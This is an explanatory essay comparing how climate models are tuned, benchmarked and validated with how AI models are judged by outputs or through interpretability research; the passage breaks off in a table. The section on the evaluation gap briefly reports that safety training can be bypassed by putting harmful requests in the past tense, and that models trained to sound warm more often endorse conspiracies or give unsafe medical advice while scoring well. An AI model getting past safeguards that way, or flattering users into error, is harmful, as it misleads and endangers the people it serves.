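# Judging AI Systems by Their Internal Processes: Lessons from Climate Model Evaluation

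## Climate models, AI models and the two ways of judging them

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Scientists use it to estimate how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. The AI model behind a chatbot is also a program, though it is mostly learned from data rather than written by programmers. People can judge both kinds of model by their output, comparing a climate model's results with past temperatures or testing an AI model on exam questions and coding tasks. They can also check whether the steps that produce the output are sound. Climate scientists began with the first method and later added the second, because a model can match the temperature record through errors that cancel each other out.

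O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* that this habit could serve as a template for the AI models now entering climate science. They argue that physics-based climate models, though also complicated, have gained trust because scientists can sometimes trace a success or a failure to a particular part. It is harder to say whether the template extends to general-purpose AI systems, which write code and answer medical questions, because nobody designed their parts to represent anything in particular.

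### Equations on a grid

The idea behind climate models is older than the computer. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a book on forecasting the weather with differential equations. He needed six weeks to calculate an eight-hour forecast by hand, according to a 2026 article by Birgit Hassler and three co-authors in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. The first computerized forecast followed in 1950, and by the 1970s scientists had models in which the atmosphere, ocean and ice affected one another.

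A modern model does what Richardson did, but faster. It divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion for each box, one time step after another. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual width of a box in a global model as 25 to 300 kilometres. That is far too coarse to represent a single cloud, so the model needs parameterizations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small to compute directly. One cloud parameterization uses the average humidity and temperature of a box to estimate how much of it is covered by cloud. A more elaborate one represents plumes of warm, moist air rising from the surface. Both are approximations and contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement determines precisely at the scale of a box.

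Modellers therefore have to choose those numbers, which they do by "tuning": adjusting the uncertain parameters until the model's output is acceptably close to selected observations. For example, if they make ice crystals fall faster, the simulated atmosphere holds less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat to space. In a 2014 survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 22 of 23 modelling centres reported adjusting parameters in this way. For 70% of the centres, a decisive target was the balance between incoming and outgoing energy at the top of the atmosphere.

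Modellers care about that balance because a change of one watt per square metre typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, so one watt is only 5% of their effect, which is well within observational uncertainty. Without tuning, a model that represents clouds fairly well could still settle at the wrong temperature. But tuning can hide faults. Hourdin and colleagues note that some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because they know that their adjustments partly compensate for deficiencies elsewhere in the model.

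### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Three further terms describe how the climate, real or simulated, reacts to a disturbance.

A forcing is a change in the planet's energy budget with an outside cause, such as a rise in carbon dioxide. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre, before the surface has warmed or cooled in response. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest full assessment by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), estimated that human greenhouse gas emissions had added 3.84 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019. Aerosols mostly have the opposite effect. They are tiny airborne particles, many of them from pollution, that scatter sunlight and act as seeds for cloud droplets. The chapter estimated their forcing over the same period at −1.1 watts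 per square metre, with a range from −1.7 to −0.4. Aerosols have certainly offset some of the greenhouse warming, but the high estimate of their effect is about four times the low one.

The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the same assessment, defines a climate feedback as an interaction in which a disturbance in one climate quantity changes a second, and that change acts back on the first. In cloud feedback, warming alters the amount, height or brightness of clouds, and the altered clouds then add to the warming or reduce it. Forster and Storelvmo's chapter concluded that they add to it, by about 0.42 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a range from −0.10 to 0.94.

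Equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS, is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In its simplest form it is a division:

ECS = forcing from doubled CO₂ ÷ extra energy the planet loses per degree of warming

The chapter's central values are 3.93 watts per square metre for the forcing and, from the study of individual processes, 1.16 watts per square metre per degree for the loss. Dividing the first by the second gives a sensitivity of about 3.4°C. If only the cloud feedback changes, the top of its range reduces the loss to 0.64 and raises the sensitivity to 6.1°C, while the bottom increases the loss to 1.68 and lowers the sensitivity to 2.3°C. This arithmetic is rough, and the assessed range is narrower because the chapter also used the temperature record and evidence from ancient climates. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The calculation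 still shows why so much of climate model evaluation concerns clouds. A model's sensitivity results from how its parts interact, not from a value modellers enter, and a small change in one cloud formula can change it substantially.

### What a neural network is

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe them in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by the neurons of the brain. Each node takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds the results, applies a simple rule and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. The connection strengths are called weights, and the largest models have billions or even trillions of these adjustable numbers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

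Training sets the weights. Developers begin with random values, run the network on an example, measure the error and nudge every weight in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how much the error would grow if each weight were slightly larger. Developers repeat this calculation over a huge number of examples. In an image network, the first layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

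Tuning a climate model and training an AI model both involve adjusting numbers until the output fits. But a climate modeller tunes a limited set of parameters inside formulas that people wrote to represent clouds, sea ice or soil. An AI developer starts with an architecture that could serve almost any purpose. Training supplies nearly everything that makes the model good at a particular task, and the parts of the trained model are not labelled with what they do.

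This is why people call neural networks "black boxes", though the phrase is slightly misleading. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and every activation. Few scientists can measure their subject so completely. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about the current situation, because networks spread information across many neurons at once and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. The two accounts are compatible, since people with access to a model can read all of its weights and activations, but few can say what most of them mean.

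Interpretability research tries to close that gap. The aim of its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, is "to understand the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities", according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Its methods need large simplifying assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these methods can mislead people who misuse them.

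Climate modellers have an advantage over AI researchers in finding the part at fault, because the parts of a climate model have names, but they may still fail to find it. O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the parts are fuzzy. Once the parts are running together, the behaviour of the whole comes from their interaction, and scientists cannot always assign it to one of them.

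### Four terms for checking a model

Climate scientists have several terms for testing a model, which they used rather loosely until recently. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) distinguished four of these terms in *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models*. Their definitions cover only climate models, so the last column below is an analogy.

| Term | What it checks | Climate example | AI counterpart |
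|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the code correctly carries out the processes its designers specified | The simulation neither creates nor destroys energy or air | A network gives the same outputs after engineers move it to new chips |
| Process validation | How well the model represents real-world processes, given its intended use | Simulated rain depends on humidity as real rain does | Interpretability research finds that a sound computation lies behind an answer |
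| Evaluation | How simulations compare with one or more sets of observations | Simulated twentieth-century temperatures against measured ones | A medical model's diagnoses against what patients turned out to have |
| Benchmarking | How good the finished model is by standards chosen beforehand | Error scores for many models on temperature, rainfall and other variables | A score on a fixed set of coding problems |

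Benchmarking is the concept that carries over best from climate models to AI models. In both fields, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. But Hassler and colleagues want benchmarks to help users pick a model for a particular job rather than to find the "best" one, because a climate model's rank depends heavily on the chosen measure and even on the chosen set of observations.

AI researchers use "evaluation" for almost any systematic assessment of a system, including benchmarks, whereas Hassler and colleagues reserve it for comparison with observations. The standards of comparison also differ. Thermometers and satellites have gaps and biases, but they measure the climate that the model simulates, while the only reference for many AI tests is an answer key that someone wrote.

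Verification has a looser counterpart in AI. Engineers can confirm that a computer multiplies a neural network's weights correctly, but this check covers very little, because no designer specified what the weights should do. The same kind of check covers a good deal of physics in a climate model, since the designers wrote Newton's laws and the laws of thermodynamics into the code.

Process validation matters most here, but it is also where the analogy between climate models and AI models is weakest. Researchers can compare a climate model's cloud formula with real clouds. When a language model summarizes a contract, there is no real-world process that its internal computation ought to copy, and several quite different computations might be acceptable, so a researcher first has to decide what would count as a sound one. The analogy is much closer for neural networks that forecast the weather,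 because they model the same atmosphere that climate models do.

Hassler and colleagues admit that their four terms overlap, and weather forecasters use some of them differently. But according to the paper's comparison of the terms, scientists can apply process validation to simulations of the future, but not evaluation or benchmarking.

### The case that nobody can check in advance

That line matters because people want climate models to project the future, and nobody has observations from the 2080s. Hassler and colleagues warn that a model may match past observations well and still give unreliable projections. Conditions are already changing. Forster and colleagues (2026) report in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was growing by 0.27°C per decade, partly because the cooling effect of aerosols has weakened. Good results for the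 twentieth century's mixture of gases and particles therefore don't show that a model will handle the twenty-first century's mixture well.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they release a system. They can test it on thousands of known tasks, but users will give it others. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release often overstates how useful a system is in practice and fails to predict how it will behave. One reason is that a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test by using a shortcut that doesn't help elsewhere. Another is that safety training can fail when a user merely puts a harmful request in the past tense.

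One experiment they describe is especially close to the climate problem. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so the scores gave little reason to choose one over another.

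The parallel is limited because a climate projection takes decades to test, while an AI system may meet its first unfamiliar request within minutes of release, and its developers can then correct it. This makes extrapolation less risky where the errors are everyday ones, but it helps little where a single failure would do great harm or where nobody would notice the failure.

In both fields, a good score on known cases supports a claim about an unknown case only if we assume that whatever produced the right answers before will keep working under the new conditions. We can test that assumption directly by studying the process.

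### Internal computation and written reasoning

For AI models, "process" has two easily confused meanings. One is the internal computation, in which activations pass through the model's layers. This mechanism corresponds to the physics inside a climate model. The other is the written reasoning that many recent systems produce before they answer, which researchers call a "chain of thought".

A language model generates its written reasoning in the same way as it generates its answer. The reasoning affects what the model writes next, because the network takes in its earlier words as it produces later ones, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains on difficult problems from systems that work this way. But the reasoning does not directly show the model's workings, even though it looks as if it does. The cloud cover that a climate model prints for a box is the number it used in its calculation,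 whereas a language model's statement that it ruled out an option for some reason may or may not match the computation underneath.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a reasoning system solves a riddle whose answer is coffee beans. The system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", and in the next sentence prefers the coffee beans. The answer is right, but the stated reasons hardly lead to it. The written reasoning is part of the system's output, so a grader who marked it would still be judging output. A researcher would have to look at the network's activations to find out what made it choose coffee beans.

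## Arguments for and against judging a model by its workings

Examining a network's activations takes far more effort than checking its answers, so anyone who wants to judge AI models by their workings has to explain why the effort is worthwhile. The most developed argument for doing so comes from climate science, where researchers now use neural networks to make forecasts, add local detail to coarse simulations and imitate slower climate models.

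Researchers usually try to make sense of neural networks with "explainable AI", a family of methods for finding out which parts of the input mattered to a trained network. O'Loughlin and colleagues consider these methods useful but insufficient. One problem is that different methods can give conflicting explanations. In a study they cite, 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. The study also asked people online how they would resolve a conflict. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

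### Three levels of understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performed, for instance its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding is being able to justify trust in the model by showing how its output depends on its input. Component-level understanding is being able to point to a part of the model as the reason it works well or badly.

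Some researchers argue that explainable AI usually stops at the statistical level. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows which features of the input mattered near that one case. SHAP removes features in different combinations and averages how much removing each one changes the output. A third method calculates how steeply the output changes with each input. Researchers who applied it to a network that estimates local surface temperature found that the network relied most on air temperature at four heights, which makes physical sense. But two networks that computed the same function by different steps would get the same results from all three methods, so the results can be reassuring without showing how the network reaches its answer.

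O'Loughlin and colleagues' main example of component-level understanding is a 1995 study of atmosphere models. Gleckler and colleagues noticed that the models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in the Southern Hemisphere, away from the pole, which is the wrong direction. They suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, because models at the time differed considerably in how clouds affected radiation. When they redid the calculation with observed cloud effects instead of simulated ones, the heat flowed toward the pole. A sceptic could object that this is still only a comparison of inputs and outputs. O'Loughlin and colleagues answer that the swap isolated one part of the models, and that there is a physical reason why errors in clouds would change the heat reaching the ocean.

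They also cite examples from machine learning. One network forecast the weather well but became unstable beyond about ten days. Its developers traced the fault to a mathematical step, the Fourier transform, which treats the globe as a flat sheet with its opposite edges joined and so causes errors at the poles. A later version used the equivalent step for a sphere and stayed stable for up to a year. Ordinary testing had revealed the trouble near the poles, but a list of influential inputs would be unlikely to have led anyone to the cause.

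People designed the faulty step, so they knew what it was for. The same is true of the network layers that Beucler and colleagues built to enforce conservation of energy. The image generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2018 is closer to a chatbot in that nobody designed its neurons for particular purposes. Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons responsible for trees or for doors, and turning up the tree neurons produced more or bigger trees without changing the rest of the picture. Researchers can therefore sometimes find meaningful parts in a network after training, though a picture of a church is much easier to check than a legal summary.

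O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that a climate model's sensitivity may escape explanation. They also say in a footnote that a robust statistical relationship could be worth more than knowledge of how a single part works. They defend component-level understanding mainly as a way to identify what to fix.

Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, agree that models should be evaluated partly on how they represent physical processes. In their example, a network can predict ozone pollution well by relying largely on its correlation with temperature, then fail when emissions or wildfire smoke change that relationship. O'Loughlin's group wants scientists to build known physics into networks where they can, but Kelp's group would rather check large models after training, because the known equations cover only part of the Earth system and imposing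 them could prevent a network from learning the rest. Chatbot developers hardly face this choice, because they have no equations for good advice to build in.

Some philosophers of science add that the check should depend on what the model is used for. On their view, a regional climate model has "dynamical adequacy" for projecting a monsoon if it reproduces the processes that drive the monsoon, and nobody has to show that the whole model is right. This narrower check is much more manageable, and it is probably the only kind that could apply to a system as broad as a language model.

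### What an explanation would have to do

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI in general. Its main example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish grammar requires a gender, and the system writes the masculine *el doctor*. The translation is valid, so it would pass an accuracy test. But the system may have used the masculine because that is the default in Spanish, or because it associates doctors with men.

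Suppose researchers find a neuron that controls the choice, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would be a sign of bias, or for "male", which would not. Both readings fit every training sentence. To tell which is right, researchers need a sentence where the two differ, such as one about a man who is a nurse.

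Lee and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can serve as evaluation only if it meets three standards. It must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or vary the data slightly. And it must be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave on inputs outside the familiar range. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three.

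| Method | What researchers do | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Train a second network to split activations into many candidate concepts | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Make the model answer by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | Look at which parts of the input the model weights most heavily | No | No | No |
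| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read a property from the activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Their argument is therefore about what interpretability could become. They do have a good example of why outputs alone leave questions open. In a popular test, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers discovered that models could often get the answer from just one of the two sentences. This flaw gave reason to suspect that high-scoring models used this shortcut, but it took further investigation to find out whether they did. That work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use it.

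### Are climate models modular enough to be a template?

All this assumes that climate scientists can trace errors to parts of a model. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that this is extremely difficult or even impossible. The philosopher of science O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons before disputing them.

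Lenhard and Winsberg argue that scientists can only test a climate model as a whole, a position they call confirmation holism. One reason is that the model's parts interact, which they call "fuzzy modularity". If modellers install a new cloud formula and the output changes, the cause may be how the new formula interacts with the chemistry or the vegetation. Another reason is that models contain kludges, inelegant fixes that programmers add because they improve the whole model at the time. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the old parts hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg point out that a 1998 review of an early comparison of atmosphere models reported errors that nobody had explained. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2018) adds that parameterization and tuning also erode modularity, and that modellers cannot entirely avoid either.

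O'Loughlin replies that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some errors, so diagnosis must be possible. Their examples also come from comparisons of many models at once, where knowledge of each model is scattered among many experts. A team working on its own model may do better. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the simulated surface became too warm after scientists gave a model new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the cloud components, because aerosols affect how clouds form.

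A holist could still object that the clouds caused the error only in combination with everything else, and that nobody has shown whether they account for half of the error or all of it. O'Loughlin answers that the same objection could be made to any diagnosis, and that accepting it would leave no reason to look at evidence.

This seems right, but the two sides want different kinds of knowledge. Lenhard and Winsberg want to know how much each part contributes to each success and failure. O'Loughlin is satisfied if modellers can find a faulty part and repair it. This weaker knowledge is enough for many evaluations, and climate scientists sometimes get it, though in this episode it took hundreds of runs of a model whose parts already had names.

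### No agreed mechanism, and perhaps no short one

There may seem to be nothing to judge a language model's computation against, because nothing in nature corresponds to it in the way that real clouds correspond to a climate model's cloud formula.

A partial answer is that evaluators can look for unacceptable mechanisms without settling which mechanism is correct. In the translation example, researchers may not know the right way to choose a gender, but they can recognize a wrong one. Lee and colleagues mention regulations that forbid the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions, and a model could break such a rule while giving accurate answers. This approach is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A neuron through which an applicant's sex affects a loan decision is a fault, but if researchers find no such neuron, the influence may still run through another part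 of the network.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) questions a more basic assumption, that an AI model reasons by processes people could grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation could capture what the model does, developers could have built a far smaller model. They expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

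Critics of interpretability research also point to its record. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but the result held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, then its leading approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued the opposite a month before their essay. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and noted that the law already requires explanations for some decisions.

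The compression argument is persuasive against explaining a whole model, but much weaker against explaining one failure. The scientists with the overheated climate model didn't explain the whole model, but their diagnosis fits in a sentence. The warning about unusual cases is harder to dismiss, because a partial explanation guarantees nothing about the behaviour it leaves out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside a network through "representation engineering", in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. They compare this with meteorology, where nobody predicts the weather by following every molecule. That is true, but besides the global temperature, climate scientists study things between the scale of a molecule and the planet, such as clouds, sea ice and soil. The comparison is therefore a good argument against starting with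 single neurons, but it gives little reason to avoid studying a network's parts altogether.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if researchers find a convincing mechanism, it may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two middle layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that could compute the function on their own.

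They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a very small network. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where the steps matched, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The problem grew with network size. As the middle layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several functions at once, though only up to about four functions.

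*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. A network has one input, either 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If a researcher switches off one neuron, the other still gives the right output every time. Each neuron is an equally small circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't determine which one to choose.

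The researcher can learn more by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, which would be impossible if only B mattered. The same experiment on B rules out that only A matters, leaving only the explanation that both matter. But nobody knows in general which experiments would be enough for a large network.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are drastically different from their toy networks, but two papers give reason to expect the same difficulty in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, if a network behaves roughly linearly over small ranges, some circuits with little overlap must add up to nearly the same result, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the network's size. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked at groups of 12 neurons that could switch a small language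 model's answer. In 17 of 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common that were each enough by Yavuz's measure.

Some of this variety is harmless. People can describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the resulting multiplicity as necessary to any useful theory of interpretation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed and found structurally distinct circuits that carried out the same computation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a loan model uses applicants' sex would get the same answer from each of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model.

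Having several explanations does harm when they disagree about what the evaluator wants to know. *Explanation Multiplicity* is about companies that file such explanations with regulators. It tests combinations of seven choices that an analyst has to make and concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation". A company could then choose the analysis that suits it, even without meaning to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the evidence as identifying a class of explanations that fit, with no guarantee of a single true one. A cautious evaluator would therefore report only what all the explanations in that class agree on. That may be very little, but a rival analysis of the same evidence shouldn't overturn it.

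### Fairness and the case for outcomes

If mechanisms are this hard to identify, judging every model by its results is an appealing alternative. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this for climate models. Its protocol compares physics-based models, learned models and mixtures of the two, and its scores exclude large-scale winds, such as jet streams and storm tracks.

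That omission is surprising because changes in these winds are one of the main ways warming alters regional rainfall. A model that gets them wrong would seem unfit to predict rainfall. But some learned models predict regional temperature and rainfall directly from emissions without simulating winds, so this part of the climate couldn't be tested in them. Watson-Parris and colleagues decided against separate tracks and adopted "the principle of evaluating all models on their predictive outcomes". They also point out that heavy tuning may have fitted physics-based models too closely to the present climate. A test that rewarded familiar mechanisms could therefore favour models with this fault.

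Similarly, a regulator that accepted only AI systems with circuits that researchers could read might exclude a safer system that was harder to read.

Even so, Watson-Parris and colleagues don't rely only on scores against the recent record. They admit that a model could reproduce the past through chance correlations that break down later, especially for regional rainfall. They therefore require a model to pass basic physical checks, such as energy conservation, before it receives any score, and they also test it on ancient climates. They leave whether a model is right for the right reasons partly to separate work on individual processes.

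Their principle is a sensible way to compare different kinds of models. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a forecast of rainfall in 2050, and Watson-Parris and colleagues themselves call the link between their scores and accuracy in 2050 a working hypothesis.

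## Comparing many models with one record

ClimateBench depends on many teams running the same experiments and publishing the results in the same format. Climate scientists have organized such exercises, called intercomparisons, since the 1980s, but have only recently been able to score new models automatically.

### The same experiments for every model

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, or AMIP, began in 1989, according to project notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Atmosphere models need sea surface temperatures as input. In AMIP, every team uses the observed temperatures and sea ice, so a badly simulated ocean can't explain a poor result.

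In 1995 climate scientists set up the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to compare coupled models, in which the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. According to Hassler and colleagues, it has grown from 21 models running a single experiment to more than 100 models, hundreds of experiments and over 15 petabytes of archived output.

To take part, a team has to complete a set of runs known as the DECK, short for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (German for "climate"). The table shows the main ones. The historical run was a separate requirement in the sixth round, CMIP6, but CMIP lists it among the core experiments for the seventh.

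| Run | What the team imposes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| piControl | Constant pre-industrial conditions | Seeing whether the model drifts, and how much its climate varies naturally |
| amip | Observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice since 1979 | Testing the atmosphere without the simulated ocean |
| historical | Estimated past greenhouse gases, aerosols, eruptions and sunlight | Comparing the whole model with the observed record |
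| 1pctCO2 | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | Measuring warming during a gradual rise |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Four times as much carbon dioxide, all at once | Estimating sensitivity and feedbacks |

The two carbon dioxide runs have no counterpart in the observed record, which contains no sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They are useful because every model gets the same disturbance, so scientists can study how the models react as well as how closely they match the past.

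The comparison also requires all the models to use the same forcing. If one team assumed more air pollution than another, their models could warm differently even with identical physics. The input4MIPs project therefore distributes standard forcing data. Such details are easy to get wrong. input4MIPs' *2025-04-15 update* (2025) warned teams about errors in the volcanic and solar entries of a table in the draft plan for CMIP7.

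Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) published the final plan as *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. The plan expands the baseline experiments and puts more emphasis on runs in which modellers specify carbon dioxide emissions and the model calculates how much stays in the air. It also prioritises a group of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, that will support the next IPCC report.

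### What CMIP6 could not automate

Before CMIP6, climate scientists hoped to evaluate each simulation automatically as soon as a modelling centre published it. This was computationally feasible, but Hassler and colleagues report that the files often departed from the format or labelling that every centre had agreed to use. Even departures that seemed trivial stopped the software from processing the files.

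The replacement is the Rapid Evaluation Framework, which Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*. Its developers released a version for CMIP6 data in October 2025 and one for CMIP7 in March 2026. When a centre publishes new output, the framework identifies which tests it can run with the available files, runs them and posts the numbers and maps on a public website. This time the organizers decided in advance that the framework would not evaluate published files that break the formatting rules.

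The tests cover, among other things, the area of sea ice lost per degree of warming, the Atlantic overturning circulation, El Niño and climate sensitivity. Some compare relationships between variables, such as how plant growth depends on temperature, in the model and in observations. This comes closer to checking a process than comparing maps of average temperature does.

The first version has large gaps. It uses only monthly averages, so it cannot assess storms or other short-lived extremes. The developers dropped a test of the heat stored in the ocean because none of the software packages they had chosen could calculate it. Most of the tests also ignore uncertainty in the observations, so the difference between two models' scores may be smaller than the difference between two sets of measurements.

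Hoffman and colleagues give an example of a global summary that hides regional errors. In one model, global plant growth peaks at about the right time of year, though the seasonal swing is too weak. In the tropics, however, the model has too much growth and the timing is worse. In many places its peak comes four months or more too early or too late.

They therefore warn against using the scores to separate good models from bad ones, and say that improvements have to come from studying the mechanisms in detail. They also think nobody could tune a physics-based model to do well on every test, because there are so many tests and the reference datasets disagree with one another. That is plausible for the full set, but a centre could still tune its model for the few scores that users look at most.

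### How to build a skill score

Suppose a model gives temperatures of 14, 21 and 27°C for three regions of equal size, and the observed temperatures are 15, 20 and 25°C. The errors are −1, +1 and +2. Their average is only 0.67°C, because the negative error offsets one of the positive ones. To prevent this, scientists usually square the errors, average the squares and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square error:

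RMSE = √[((−1)² + 1² + 2²) ÷ 3] = √2 ≈ 1.41°C

An RMSE of 1.41°C means little until we compare it with other models' errors. To make such comparisons, Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux introduced the portrait diagram in 2008. It is a grid of coloured cells with models along one side and variables along the other. Each cell's colour shows how a model's RMSE compares with the median model's. If the median model's error is 2°C, our model's value is (1.41 − 2) ÷ 2 = −0.29, so its error is 29% smaller than the median.

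A skill score expresses the same comparison so that higher is better:

S = 1 − E_model ÷ E_baseline

Here E is the error, and the baseline can be any reference forecast. With the median model as the baseline, S = 1 − 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.29, which is the portrait diagram's number with the sign reversed. A perfect model scores 1, and one whose error equals the baseline's scores 0. The score has no lower limit, and a model with an error of 6°C would score −2.

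The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Against a better baseline, with an error of 1.2°C, the same model would score −0.18 and look like a failure.

Squaring the errors stops a warm region from offsetting a cold one, but errors can still cancel within a region. If too much sunlight and too little trapped heat cancel there, the temperature is right and the region adds nothing to the RMSE.

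### Rankings, and what they say about the future

Gleckler and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed considerably from one variable to the next, and they cautioned against any single index of performance. The ranking also changes with the choice of observations. A model that simulates rainfall well may simulate sea surface temperatures poorly, so its overall rank depends on how much weight each variable gets.

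The more serious problem is that people mainly want to know about the future. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite a 2010 paper in which Knutti and colleagues found that skill at simulating the present climate was only weakly related to the size of the warming or other changes that models projected. Choosing the models with the best scores would therefore have done little to narrow the forecasts, and a general score was a poor guide to which projection to believe. Present-day skill could still be useful, since a model could score well on the things that matter for the future and badly on the rest.

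For a long time, climate scientists usually gave every model equal weight in the average, an approach called "model democracy". In CMIP6, some models warmed too fast in recent decades and pulled up the average, so the IPCC gave them less weight. Some researchers later suggested the simpler rule of leaving out any model that warms by less than 1.4°C or more than 2.2°C by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled.

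The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts this rule as a stopgap but objects to making it permanent. If a single number determines which models count, modellers will tune for it. A model with a poor cloud formula and many adjustable settings could then beat one with a better formula and fewer settings. The post compares judging models this way to buying a used car after a short test drive without looking under the hood. It suggests setting minimum standards on several measures instead, so a team gains nothing by tuning far beyond the pass mark.

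The argument about incentives is convincing, but the rule still has a purpose. Someone planning flood defences has to use some set of models now, and including those that have already warmed too much skews the projections. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we count a bad result on recent warming against a model without treating a good result as proof that its physics is sound.

### ClimateBench v2

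The October 2026 protocol by Watson-Parris and colleagues takes roughly this approach. Its target is how regional temperature and rainfall will change by 2050 compared with 1995–2014. Nobody can check that yet, so the protocol uses three levels of substitute tests.

The first level is the set of physical entry checks, and the table gives some of them.

| Check | Run | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Energy entering and leaving the planet balances | Pre-industrial control | Within 0.5 watts per square metre |
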